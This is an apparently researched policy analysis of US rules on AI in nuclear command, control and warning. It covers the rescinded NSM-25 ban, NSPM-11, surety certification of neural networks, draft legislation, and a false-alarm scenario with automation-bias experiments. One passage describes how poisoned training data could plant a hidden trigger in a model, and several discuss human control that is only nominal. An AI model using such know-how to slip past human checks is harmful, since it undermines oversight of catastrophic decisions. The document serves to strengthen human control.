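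The word "hereby" means that the rescission took effect at once, and the memorandum has no transitional clause, so "replaces" is weak evidence that the old guidance continues until the new guidance arrives. There is a better argument that the prohibition survives in lower-level documents. Trump told agencies to bring their own policies into line after the new guidance came out, and did not cancel those policies in the meantime. If the Pentagon had copied the nuclear prohibition into an internal instruction, the copy could still be in force. No public example has come to light.

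Trump withdrew a ban on removing people from nuclear decisions, but he did not order or approve their removal. The posture review and section 1638 don't depend on NSM-25, so both survived, as did the classified guidance on nuclear employment and the department's nuclear surety rules. The ban had restated an existing policy, so rescinding it didn't cancel that policy. However, an official who proposes to automate a step in missile warning no longer has to get past a written ban in the government's AI rules.

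The human chain of command that NSPM-11 requires is only a partial substitute, because it does little to keep people involved in informing the president. The memorandum's requirement that AI be "controllable" helps even less. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", so an automated warning system would qualify if a supervisor watched it and could step in. Such a supervisor is usually described as "on the loop", because the system carries on unless the person intervenes.

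Nothing in the public text suggests that the drafters set out to change nuclear policy. Trump complained that earlier administrations had created too much bureaucracy and become dependent on single vendors, and the sentence on nuclear weapons may simply have been removed along with everything else. Outside readers disagreed about how much the memorandum changed in general. The privacy group EPIC titled its notice *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense, "I don't see it as a dramatic break", and approved of its emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability. For nuclear command, both are partly right. The memorandum keeps a general demand for testing but drops the only sentence about nuclear weapons and the detailed practices that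 would have applied to a launch detector.

### Where a replacement could be

Besides the rewritten Directive 3000.09, two documents that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 could contain a new nuclear rule. Both were due by September 3, 2026.

One is a policy for governing AI in national security systems, the natural successor to the 2024 framework. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets government-wide security policy for these systems, was to issue it with the White House budget office. The legal definition of a national security system includes systems for the command and control of military forces, so the policy should apply to NC3. But Trump asked the drafters to stay as close as they could to M-25-21, the budget office's rules for ordinary government AI. Rules written for agencies that pay benefits or process permits are unlikely to include a clause on nuclear launch, so someone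 would have to add one deliberately.

The other is a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". Nuclear command fits that description, and an annex could include details that no public document would, such as which steps in missile warning are critical and what an officer must check before passing on an alert. A classified rule could bind the Pentagon as firmly as a public one, and its precision might make it more useful to the people who have to follow it.

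A secret rule would do much less for outsiders. It couldn't reassure allies or persuade adversaries that a software fault will not cause an American launch, which is part of the purpose of a human-control rule. Outsiders also couldn't tell if a later administration removed it. The sentence in the posture review and the ban in the framework were both public, so the government evidently saw no danger in stating the basic principle openly.

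Neither the annex nor the governance policy had appeared publicly by early December 2026. The White House may have issued the annex on time without announcing it, so its absence is no evidence of a delay. The absence of the governance policy is only weak evidence of one, because the committee restricts some of its documents.

NSPM-11 also set a deadline of October 3, 2026, for a joint strategy on AI risk and for standard methods of testing national security AI. Good testing methods could help fill the gap that the high-impact practices left. But they would not establish who has to take part in a nuclear decision, and a well-tested system can still operate without a person.

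### What the administration said in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon told the *Washington Post* that a human stays in the loop for nuclear weapons. Liang reports that the department was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Because the dispute was in the news, the department had good reason to reassure people about the use of AI in nuclear weapons.

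The statement is evidence of what officials were willing to say in public. But the 2024 framework was still in force in February, so the department was describing something it was already obliged to do. The statement can't show what the Pentagon has considered itself obliged to do since June, and a comment to a newspaper isn't binding.

In May, the Trump administration made a more formal statement in its national report for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both in informing the president and in carrying out a decision to "initiate or terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of existing policy. The promise is the best evidence that the administration accepts the rule as its own, including the part about informing the president. The United States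 had voted against a UN resolution on the same subject five months earlier, but given the later promise, the administration probably objected to the resolution rather than to human control.

The report's wording seems to combine "in all cases" from the posture review with "initiate or terminate" from the framework. Both earlier texts, however, require a human for *actions critical to* informing and executing a decision, and the report omits that phrase. Without it, the rule might look broader, since it no longer seems limited to critical actions. The drafters may only have been shortening a long sentence, but the change might also weaken the rule. The older wording requires a person for each critical action, whereas the Pentagon could argue that the newer wording requires only one person somewhere in the warning process, even if software handles every other step.

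The report also came out about a month before NSPM-11. A memorandum on domestic AI rules doesn't withdraw a statement to a treaty conference, and the Arms Control Association still listed the report as current US policy when it reviewed its list in July. Other governments can reasonably expect the United States to honor the statement, though none could enforce it.

No posture review had replaced the 2022 one by the summer of 2026. In a statement to the same conference, the United States named the 2026 National Defense Strategy and National Security Strategy as its most recently published nuclear policies. The Arms Control Association cites neither in its list of American statements on human control, which suggests they don't repeat the rule.

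The Pentagon has been working on a Nuclear Strategy Review, led by Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the review would put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes. Colby said the aim was to give the president and the secretary "credible, rational nuclear options". More options would mean more planning work, which would make software that drafts and compares strike plans more attractive. The people who prepare those plans inform the president's decision, so the review would be a sensible place to restate the rule in full.

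The rule may not be in a public document. By law, the Pentagon must report to Congress on revised nuclear employment guidance before putting it into effect, but the Arms Control Association expects that any public description could be muted. A rule on human control could therefore end up in guidance that only a few committee members can read.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could put an actual prohibition into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on June 10, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. According to Liang, the draft would categorically prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Three Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, sought such a ban in 2023 with Republican Representative Ken Buck. Markey and Lieu also supported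 section 1638, and the new ban would give them the firm rule that the 2025 act did not.

The ban would settle two cases that Directive 3000.09 leaves in doubt: a program that sends valid launch orders to human crews, and a machine that launches a prepared strike when its sensors report nuclear explosions on American soil. Both would be making the decision to launch, whether or not people then turned the keys. The committee's wording is based on who decides to launch, which is a much better test for nuclear weapons than who selected the target.

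The word "detonation" could cause confusion because a warhead's fuze triggers the explosion automatically, long after the last human decision. The committee surely didn't mean to outlaw fuzes, and the natural reading is that whoever ordered the strike made the decision to detonate. A definition in the final text would remove the doubt.

The ban does not cover informing a decision, so the Pentagon could use AI to detect a launch, judge whether it was an attack, and draft the options, as long as the president chose among them. That makes the draft law narrower on this point than the 2022 posture review, the 2024 framework and the report of May 2026, but as a statute it would be far harder to revoke than any of them.

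Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, wanted to go further. On June 2 she introduced a separate bill to ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left that proposal out. Depending on how it defines targeting, her bill could cover the tool that drafts strike options, which neither the directive nor the committee's ban clearly covers. Planners might then lose software that helps them find a less destructive option, a benefit that Congress praised in section 1638. Requiring human planners to check every target would keep most of that benefit, though it would be harder to enforce than a ban. Gillibrand's proposal would still not restrict AI in missile warning.

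The rest of the committee's framework deals with autonomous weapons and military AI more generally. It largely follows a bill that the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8, and the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but the draft would also add detail to the familiar phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets.

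The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful part of the bill for nuclear command if the repository included warning software. False alarms are rare and each one is evidence of how a system fails, so the Pentagon needs a record of every one. It is unclear from Liang's account whether software that only informs people would count as a covered system.

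The bill could be hard to enforce. It would give the Pentagon's independent testing office the large new job of confirming that covered systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on June 5. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous systems and military AI and to consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and defers more to the department. Liang mentions no nuclear ban in the House text. If there is none, the ban depends on the Senate's negotiators, because the two chambers must agree on a single bill and often drop provisions that only one wrote.

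Liang wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would finally pass. By early December 2026 there was no sign that Congress had enacted them, so the nuclear ban still had no legal force.

### The texts compared

The table first lists the American texts that the government has issued or ordered, then the bills still before Congress, with each group in order of date. "Informing" means that the rule also covers people who detect an attack, assess it or prepare options for the president.

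| Text | Who is bound | Deciding only, or informing too? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Nobody by law; it states Pentagon policy | Informing and executing, with any kind of machine | No public replacement, but its authority under a new administration is doubtful |
| NSM-25 framework, October 2024 | The Pentagon and other agencies using AI in national security systems | Informing and executing | Almost certainly not; rescinded June 5, 2026 |
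| Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, December 2024 | The US government, as a statement of policy without an enforceable duty | Neither expressly; it protects human action in executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| Pentagon statement to the *Washington Post*, February 2026 | Nobody | At least deciding | A description of policy at the time |
| US report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | Nobody by law; it is a political commitment | Informing and executing | Not publicly withdrawn |
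| NSPM-11, June 2026 | The Pentagon and other national security agencies | No nuclear rule; it requires respect for a human chain of command | Yes |
| Governance policy and classified annex under NSPM-11 | National security agencies | Unknown | Due September 3, 2026; no public copy of either |
| Gillibrand bill, June 2026 | Not specified in public summaries | Targeting, which is part of informing | No |
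| House committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 | The Pentagon, if enacted | No nuclear rule reported | No |
| Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 | The Pentagon, if enacted | Deciding only | No |

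## Do the Pentagon's nuclear safety rules cover AI?

Nuclear weapons have their own safety rules, so a gap in the Pentagon's AI policies doesn't necessarily leave AI in nuclear systems unregulated. These rules cover AI in a nuclear weapon system because the armed services must certify all the system's software before using it. They are strict enough to keep most machine learning away from anything that can arm or launch a weapon. But the public rules barely address systems that warn of an attack or advise the president, and the main directive on nuclear command and control is classified.

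### The four surety standards

The Pentagon calls the safety, security and control of its nuclear weapons "nuclear surety". The main public text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction that took effect on December 17, 2024. It binds the whole department, including STRATCOM. Its four standards require procedures, safeguards and design features to prevent:

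- a nuclear explosion from a weapon that is in an accident or that an aircrew has jettisoned;
- deliberate arming, launch or release without war orders or direction from a competent authority;
- inadvertent arming, launch or release, in normal conditions or credible abnormal ones;
- unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised launch of a weapon.

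"Prevent" means making such an event as unlikely as possible, since the department doesn't promise absolute assurance.

The standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* (2024). The reference to digital means is new and may not be fully in force yet, because changes to the standards take effect only after the department and the armed services revise their detailed rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a policy directive from January, implements the new instruction, but the Air Force's public software manual still has the older wording.

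The 2024 instruction doesn't mention AI, autonomy or machine learning. Its closest reference is a requirement to assess threats from "emerging and disruptive technologies", which it groups with cyberattacks and compromised suppliers. It also requires the services to certify software before nuclear operations and re-evaluate it throughout a system's life. A neural network is software, so it needs certification like any other program.

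The standards also address a case that Directive 3000.09 leaves in doubt, in which a program sends human crews a launch order that no president has given. The launch would be unauthorised whether a fault or an intruder caused it, and the standards require measures against both. They are less clear about a machine that retaliates automatically. If a president had approved the machine in advance, its defenders could argue that a competent authority had directed the launch.

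### Is command and control part of the weapon system?

The instruction defines a nuclear weapon system as a nuclear weapon and its means of delivery, with the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures and people. This clearly includes missiles, bombers and their crews. It also includes the underground launch centres, which the Air Force certifies as part of the missile system. Warning satellites and programs that draft strike options don't deliver weapons, and calling them "support equipment" would stretch the term.

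The Department of Defense treats nuclear command and control, which it defines as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, as a separate subject. The instruction covers its safety, security and control in one sentence, which refers readers to another directive, S-5210.81. A few officials also have duties involving command systems. For example, an assistant secretary oversees the physical security of critical command facilities, and the Pentagon's testing director reports on whether command systems would survive in realistic conditions. Neither duty involves checking whether a computer's assessment of an attack is correct.

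The definition of a weapon system is a better guide to which equipment needs certification than the definition of "control", which explains what the surety programme is meant to achieve. The definition of "control" does give some support to a broader reading of the instruction, because it includes measures that "control and direct nuclear forces" to prevent unauthorised use. That describes much of the network that carries launch orders.

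### How the Air Force certifies a nuclear system

Each military department certifies its own nuclear systems. The Air Force operates the land-based missiles and the bombers, and its process is public. The table lists the steps in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, last changed in March 2026), with an assessment of whether each would work for a machine-learning model, whose behaviour comes from data rather than line-by-line instructions.

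| Step | What happens | Would it work for a machine-learning model? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | The programme office describes a new item or change and how it might affect certification | Yes |
| Requirements plan | Certifying offices decide which tasks and evidence the item needs | Yes, but they would have to decide what counts as evidence for learned behaviour |
| Compatibility | Engineers check the physical, electrical and environmental fit with the weapon | Yes, since this mostly concerns connections |
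| Nuclear safety design | The Air Force Safety Center judges hardware and software against detailed criteria | Only in part |
| Safety rules | A group of specialists studies the system, and an under secretary of defense approves limits on its operation | Yes; the limits could restrict what the model does |
| Technical orders | The Air Force approves instructions for operation, maintenance and troubleshooting | In part, because nobody could list all the ways the model might fail |
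| Operational certification | The first unit trains, screens its personnel for reliability and passes an inspection | Yes |
| Listing and monitoring | The item joins a master list, and any change that affects certification restarts the process | Yes, but retraining the model would probably restart it every time |

Most of these steps would need little adaptation. The main difficulty is in the safety design step, where someone has to show what the software will and won't do. A programme office that can't meet one of that step's criteria may still ask for a deviation, which requires a risk assessment and a designated official's formal acceptance of the risk.

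### Can a learned model meet the software criteria?

The criteria are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a 60-page manual updated in August 2022. It covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon. It never mentions AI, but its definition of software includes "external parameters" and data files that affect how a weapon system operates. The weights of a neural network, the numbers it learns in training, fit that description. A programme office would therefore have to certify the weights as well as the short program that runs the network.

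A small, fixed network could meet several of the criteria. The manual forbids software to modify its own instructions, and only certified configurations may enter service, so a model couldn't keep learning after deployment, but one with frozen weights could comply. The manual recommends the programming languages Ada, C and C++, and engineers can write a small network in C. It also forbids random execution in software that cancels a launch command or makes a weapon safe. Engineers can build a frozen network that always gives the same output for the same input, though this wouldn't stop it from making the same mistake each time it received a given input.

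Showing that the network behaves safely is much harder. Developers must trace each safety requirement down to the smallest unit of software, usually a single function, and independent reviewers must find the source code "intelligible and easily audited". A reviewer of ordinary software can find the lines that reject a damaged launch code, but in a neural network that behaviour would be spread across thousands or millions of weights. The reviewer could understand all the code that multiplies those weights and still not know what the network would do.

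Some of the standard tests would also lose their value. To find unused code, the Air Force prefers a test of whether every statement in a program runs. In ordinary software, this also reveals untried behaviour. But a typical neural network runs the same statements for nearly every input, so a handful of examples could pass the test and leave most of the network's behaviour unexamined. The manual accepts one kind of memory-management software if developers test every possible combination of addresses, but a neural network has too many possible inputs to test them all. The number of possible 32-by-32-pixel images in 256 shades of grey is 2,467 digits long.

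The strictest review applies to software that can start or alter a "critical signal", a command that readies a nuclear weapon for use or returns it to a safe state. A separate organisation has to confirm that the software performs its authorised functions "and nothing else", and look for sabotage. The reviewers can't belong to the same company as the developers, and the developers can't hire them onto the project for at least three years afterwards. Finally, the reviewers rebuild the software from its source code and compare the result bit by bit with the delivered copy.

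Reviewers could try something similar with a neural network by retraining it on the same data and comparing the weights. A match would show that the model came from that data, but not that the data was sound. A saboteur who planted misleading examples in the data could teach the model a hidden response to some rare input, and the retrained copy would have the same flaw. The manual has a rule against tampered compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine code, but none for training data.

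Large commercial models would fail much sooner. Except for some operating systems, developers can't use commercial software unless they can obtain and fully review its source code. The rules also bar general-purpose computers from components that affect critical signals. The Department of the Air Force doesn't allow "continuous delivery" of nuclear-critical software, because sending updates straight to users would bypass the independent reviewers. Secretary Hegseth's goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their release is incompatible with this process.

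The criteria may change. In June 2025, the Air Force Safety Center brought together more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, other agencies and industry for three days to rewrite the manual, partly to keep up with emerging technology, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*. The announcement doesn't mention AI. The center expected to publish the new edition that year, but the August 2022 version still appears to be the latest public one.

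### The rules start when a person acts

The Air Force manual has a more concrete rule on human control than any of the AI policies. Every critical signal that readies a weapon must originate in "human intent", meaning an authorised person's action. Before a launch or release, the software must receive two distinct human inputs that nobody could give by accident. It may automate the final signal only after receiving both. A single action can withdraw consent at any time before launch or release.

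These protections begin when someone acts on the weapon system and don't cover the information that led the person to act. The manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software from safety design certification because the operator "establishes human intent" by entering the targeting data. An AI program could propose a bomber's targets without certification, as long as a person entered them. The same reasoning would probably exempt a tool that drafts strike options for the president. Relying on a person to enter the data makes sense if the aim is to stop a computer from releasing a bomb by itself, but it does much less to catch a bad plan, because the person entering the coordinates may have no way to check the plan.

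The Air Force also requires its strictest review, which includes a search for sabotage, for software that protects a weapon system without any human involvement. If people are involved, the review is usually lighter. That is reasonable for an intruder alarm, because a guard can go and look, but it would be riskier for missile warning, where officers can't see the missiles for themselves.

### The classified directive on command and control

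The directive that governs nuclear command and control is S-5210.81, "U.S. Nuclear Weapons Command and Control, Safety, and Security", dated April 24, 2017. Its text is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it mentions AI.

The directive's date is weak evidence of whether it covers AI. The December 2024 instruction lists many documents "as amended" but gives only the 2017 date for this one. If the list was accurate, the directive had not been amended by then and probably had no detailed rules for modern machine learning. It could still cover AI through a general requirement, for example that people must make certain decisions or that the department must certify all software in the launch network.

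Other documents that could answer the question are also classified, including a 2015 presidential directive with almost the same title and a Pentagon instruction on securing communications used for nuclear command and control.

### Is certification enough?

An official could reasonably argue that the general AI policies don't need a nuclear section because stricter nuclear safety rules already apply. Certification is mandatory, and the developer has to prove that the software is safe, so a model should never reach the master list if nobody can explain what it will do. The classified directive may well impose similar demands on command systems, since it would be odd for the Pentagon to inspect a bomber's software line by line but neglect the network that carries the president's orders.

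The argument is convincing for weapons and launch equipment but much weaker for warning and planning, because the surety standards were written to stop unauthorised launches. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 452.1G* (2026), a parallel order for the agency that makes the warheads, is similarly meant to prevent accidents and "inadvertent or unauthorized use". If a classifier falsely detects an attack, and the president believes it and orders a strike, the order is genuine, the crews authenticate it correctly, and the missiles work as designed. The United States could therefore start a nuclear war by mistake without violating any of the four standards.

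Applying the standards to warning software wouldn't solve this problem, because they work best for equipment that has a safe state. When weapon software detects a fault it can't correct, it stops and makes the weapon safe. The Department of the Air Force generally treats a failure to launch as a problem of reliability, not safety. A warning system has no such state, since switching it off could hide a real attack. Certifiers would need limits on both false alarms and missed attacks. The "reliable" principle doesn't set those limits either.

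The Air Force's methods would still be useful for warning software. The department could require independent reviewers, frozen versions and a new certification after each retraining, though none of these would prove that an alert was correct. The classified directive may already require these steps, but the public surety rules don't.

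## What could AI do in nuclear command without breaking these rules?

An AI system could do almost all the work before the president's decision without breaking a public rule. It could merge the sensor data, judge whether an attack is under way, rank the possible responses and write the summary officials read, as long as people receive its output and the president makes the choice. Classified rules may forbid some of this. The public rules are strongest at the end of the process, where the nuclear surety standards and section 1638 apply.

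### One false alarm, step by step

Suppose that during a crisis, a fire breaks out at a fuel depot near an adversary's missile base, and infrared satellites detect it as a cluster of bright heat sources. A program combines the readings with recent intelligence and puts the chance of an attack at 87%. Radars have detected nothing, but the program gives this little weight because they couldn't detect missiles until about ten minutes after launch. It then ranks three responses: a limited strike on the base, a larger strike on the adversary's nuclear forces, and waiting for more evidence. Officers at NORAD and STRATCOM see the results and brief the president, who orders the limited strike.

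Suppose also that the project team followed the general AI policies by defining the program's use, testing it in simulations, keeping records that auditors could inspect, training the officers and installing an off switch. Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't apply before the launch crews act, because a program that only produces assessments and lists isn't a weapon system. The table shows the rules most relevant to each step.

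| Step | Most relevant public rule | Does anyone break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the data | The "reliable" principle | No; it sets no maximum error rate |
| Rating the attack as likely | The 2022 and May 2026 promises of a human in the loop for informing the president | Probably not; officers receive the rating and pass it on |
| Ranking the responses | The 2022 and May 2026 promises | Probably not; officials can reorder or reject the list |
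| Showing officials the results | The "traceable" principle and the Political Declaration's measure on automation bias | No; the records exist and the officers had training |
| Choosing and carrying out a strike | Section 1638, the surety standards and every promise of human control | No; the president chooses and the crews turn the keys |

The rating is the step closest to breaking a rule. Today the NORAD commander judges whether a warning is real. If the program sent its rating directly to the president while the commander only listened, that would probably violate the 2022 promise. If the commander read the rating aloud and said "I agree", it probably wouldn't, although the president would receive the same information.

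The ranking depends on choices that the president may never see. If the designers gave speed a high weight, waiting would come last. Switching to another supplier's model might also reverse the order of the first two options. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put commercial AI models through simulated nuclear crises, found systematic differences in how they handled escalation. No public rule requires anyone to tell the president which model ranked the options or what it was designed to favour.

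The wording on the screen can also influence the decision. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, give the example of an algorithm that detects a missile being fueled. An analyst who reads "fueling" may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion. In the scenario, "several heat sources, no radar contact" would have been more accurate than "attack likely: 87%", and might have led to a different order.

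### What counts as "critical"?

The 2022 promise covers actions "critical to informing" the president, but the Pentagon has published no test for deciding which actions those are. Depp and Scharre ask whether the phrase covers only what happens immediately around the president or also work further down the chain of command. They also ask whether an officer may simply deliver an algorithm's recommendation or must understand the data and form a separate judgment. Writing again in June 2026, they said much work remained on the American commitment.

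Both extreme readings of "critical" have problems. If only the final briefing is critical, the promise would mean very little, because software could do everything else in the scenario. If every step is critical, the Pentagon already breaks its promise whenever warning software raises an automatic alert.

A better test would be to call a step critical if an error there could change the president's decision and nobody later in the process would be likely to catch it in time. Merging the data would qualify, because officers who have only a few minutes can't redo the calculation. Sorting old satellite images for a training exercise wouldn't. The rescinded 2024 framework used a similar test for "high-impact" AI.

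The lack of a test also makes new proposals harder to judge. Participants at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to use more AI in NC3. An official deciding whether to approve the program in the scenario would have had no agreed standard to apply.

### AI that nobody classes as nuclear

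The scenario assumed that everyone knew the program was part of nuclear warning. That may be optimistic, because a president's view of a crisis also depends on ordinary intelligence and reports from conventional forces.

Suppose that two hours before the fire, an AI tool mistook fuel trucks for the adversary's mobile missile launchers and reported that the launchers had left their base. The tool was built to find targets for conventional strikes, so its builders had no reason to consider nuclear warning. An analyst put the finding in an intelligence summary without mentioning the tool, and the warning program used the summary as evidence of an attack. The officers who read the summary had no reason to suspect that an AI model had contributed to it.

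Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, considers this kind of hidden influence one of the main dangers. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors feed or could feed into the nuclear enterprise. Examples include the image-recognition models in Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, and language models that staff use to analyse a mission.

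Such tools have spread quickly. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven system to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Those targets were conventional, but in a war with a nuclear power, information from the same kind of system would affect what leaders believed about the enemy's missiles, air defences and intentions.

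STRATCOM uses AI, though it is not clear for which tasks. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse large amounts of data. His statement doesn't show that a model helps to assess attacks, but STRATCOM's reliance on AI makes it harder to separate "nuclear" AI from the rest.

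The "reliable" principle requires well-defined uses, and nobody had defined nuclear warning as a use of the targeting tool. That offers some protection, but only if someone notices the mismatch. Shanahan recommends that national security leaders require staff to disclose any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. The rule should also cover image-recognition models, which could just as easily have caused the error with the trucks. Disclosure wouldn't correct the error, but officers would know to ask for the original images.

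AI in conventional forces could also bring a nuclear crisis closer, even if it doesn't inform decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argues that autonomous weapons and AI decision support create new routes to nuclear escalation. Kimball warns that when nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, one side could mistake a cyberattack on the conventional part for an attack on its nuclear arsenal. Directive 3000.09 applies to an autonomous conventional weapon, but its text doesn't require reviewers to consider whether an enemy might interpret the weapon's attack as the start of a nuclear strike.

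### When people accept the machine's answer

Requiring a person to be involved in a decision doesn't guarantee that the person will think independently. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war. Depp and Scharre write that humans were in the loop both times, but they did not fully understand the automated systems and were not effectively in control.

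The most relevant recent experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and some features partly or fully hidden.

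The cadets first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, drawn from a 2022 survey in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

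The researchers measured over-reliance in the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Cadets gave up a correct answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these cases (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for civilians (143 of 1,592). Both totals include cases where the AI was right. In cases where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

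Both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice, much more often. Cadets did so in 44.4% of the cases where the advice contradicted them, and civilians in 45.1%. This can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

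The results are encouraging about military training, but they probably understate over-reliance in a warning centre. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while the officers in the scenario saw the program's rating first. The cadets could also check each aircraft against a guide, but an officer has no comparable way to check a merged picture of an attack. The experiment could not test what happens when a system fails to give a warning, because participants could change their answer only after receiving advice. Finally, the participants were students in an online exercise with no lives at stake.

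The cadets' tendency to trust well-tested systems more could be a weakness in nuclear warning. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told it was still in testing. The civilians made almost no distinction. Trusting a well-tested system more is reasonable only if the tests resemble the real task. An officer who heard that a launch detector had passed thousands of simulations might trust it more than the evidence justified.

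A long record of accurate results could have the same effect. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a warning program were correct every day for ten years, its operators might be poorly prepared to notice when it mistook a fire for an attack.

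Agahi cites a more recent case, the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. Agahi argues that the strike happened because people relied on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence well enough. AI's role in the strike is still disputed, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

### The case for keeping the present rules

Some people see little need for new rules because they think no leader has a reason to give up control of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to delegate a launch to machines now or in the future. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, similarly told senators in March 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

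AI might also have prevented the false alarm in the scenario. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare a heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect faulty sensors. Detecting faults would be valuable because equipment failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* adds that faster processing could give leaders more time to decide.

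AI could also help after the warning. Depp and Scharre think it could make a country's retaliatory forces more resilient, which would reduce the pressure to launch before enemy missiles arrive. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that updating hardware and software won't be enough to modernise NC3 successfully, and that AI should be part of the work if it increases resilience and preserves meaningful human control.

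These are good arguments for using AI in nuclear command, but not for leaving the rules as they are. The present rules allow both a program that filters out fires and one that mistakes them for missiles, with no clear way to tell them apart before a crisis. Faster processing is only useful if officials use the time saved to check the result, and they could just as easily use it to act sooner. Shanahan expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in launches. AI Frontiers warns that miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to start a nuclear war.

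Different uses of AI in nuclear systems should also be judged separately. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance, provided that the military prioritizes preventing catastrophe and preserving human judgment. The Federation of American Scientists considers AI in warning or decision support riskier than a model of how warheads age. An officer may have two minutes to check a warning, far less than the month an engineer can spend checking a prediction about a warhead.

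Clearer rules could speed up adoption. Depp and Scharre argue that a lack of guidance might lead the United States to miss valuable uses of AI as well as adopt dangerous ones. A programme manager who doesn't know what "human in the loop" requires may sensibly avoid AI altogether.

### Is a ban on AI launch decisions enough?

The greatest advantage of a statute like the Senate committee's draft is that it would be hard to reverse. Presidents have changed the executive branch's AI rules twice in two years, and a law would prevent a later administration from quietly accepting more risk. Depp and Scharre point to a precedent from the 1980s, when the Pentagon was developing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences.

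A narrow ban is also easy for lawmakers to explain in a sentence, and it takes away almost nothing the military wants. It matches what the United States and China agreed to in 2024, so it could support further diplomacy. Supporters can reasonably argue that a law should prohibit the clearest danger and leave technical details to people who can update them.

But the ban would change nothing in the scenario, because the president made the decision. Guerra (2025), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, calls a statutory human in the loop "essential but insufficient", which seems right. A ban would be worth passing for the systems it covers, including a machine that retaliates by itself, as long as Congress didn't treat the problem as solved.

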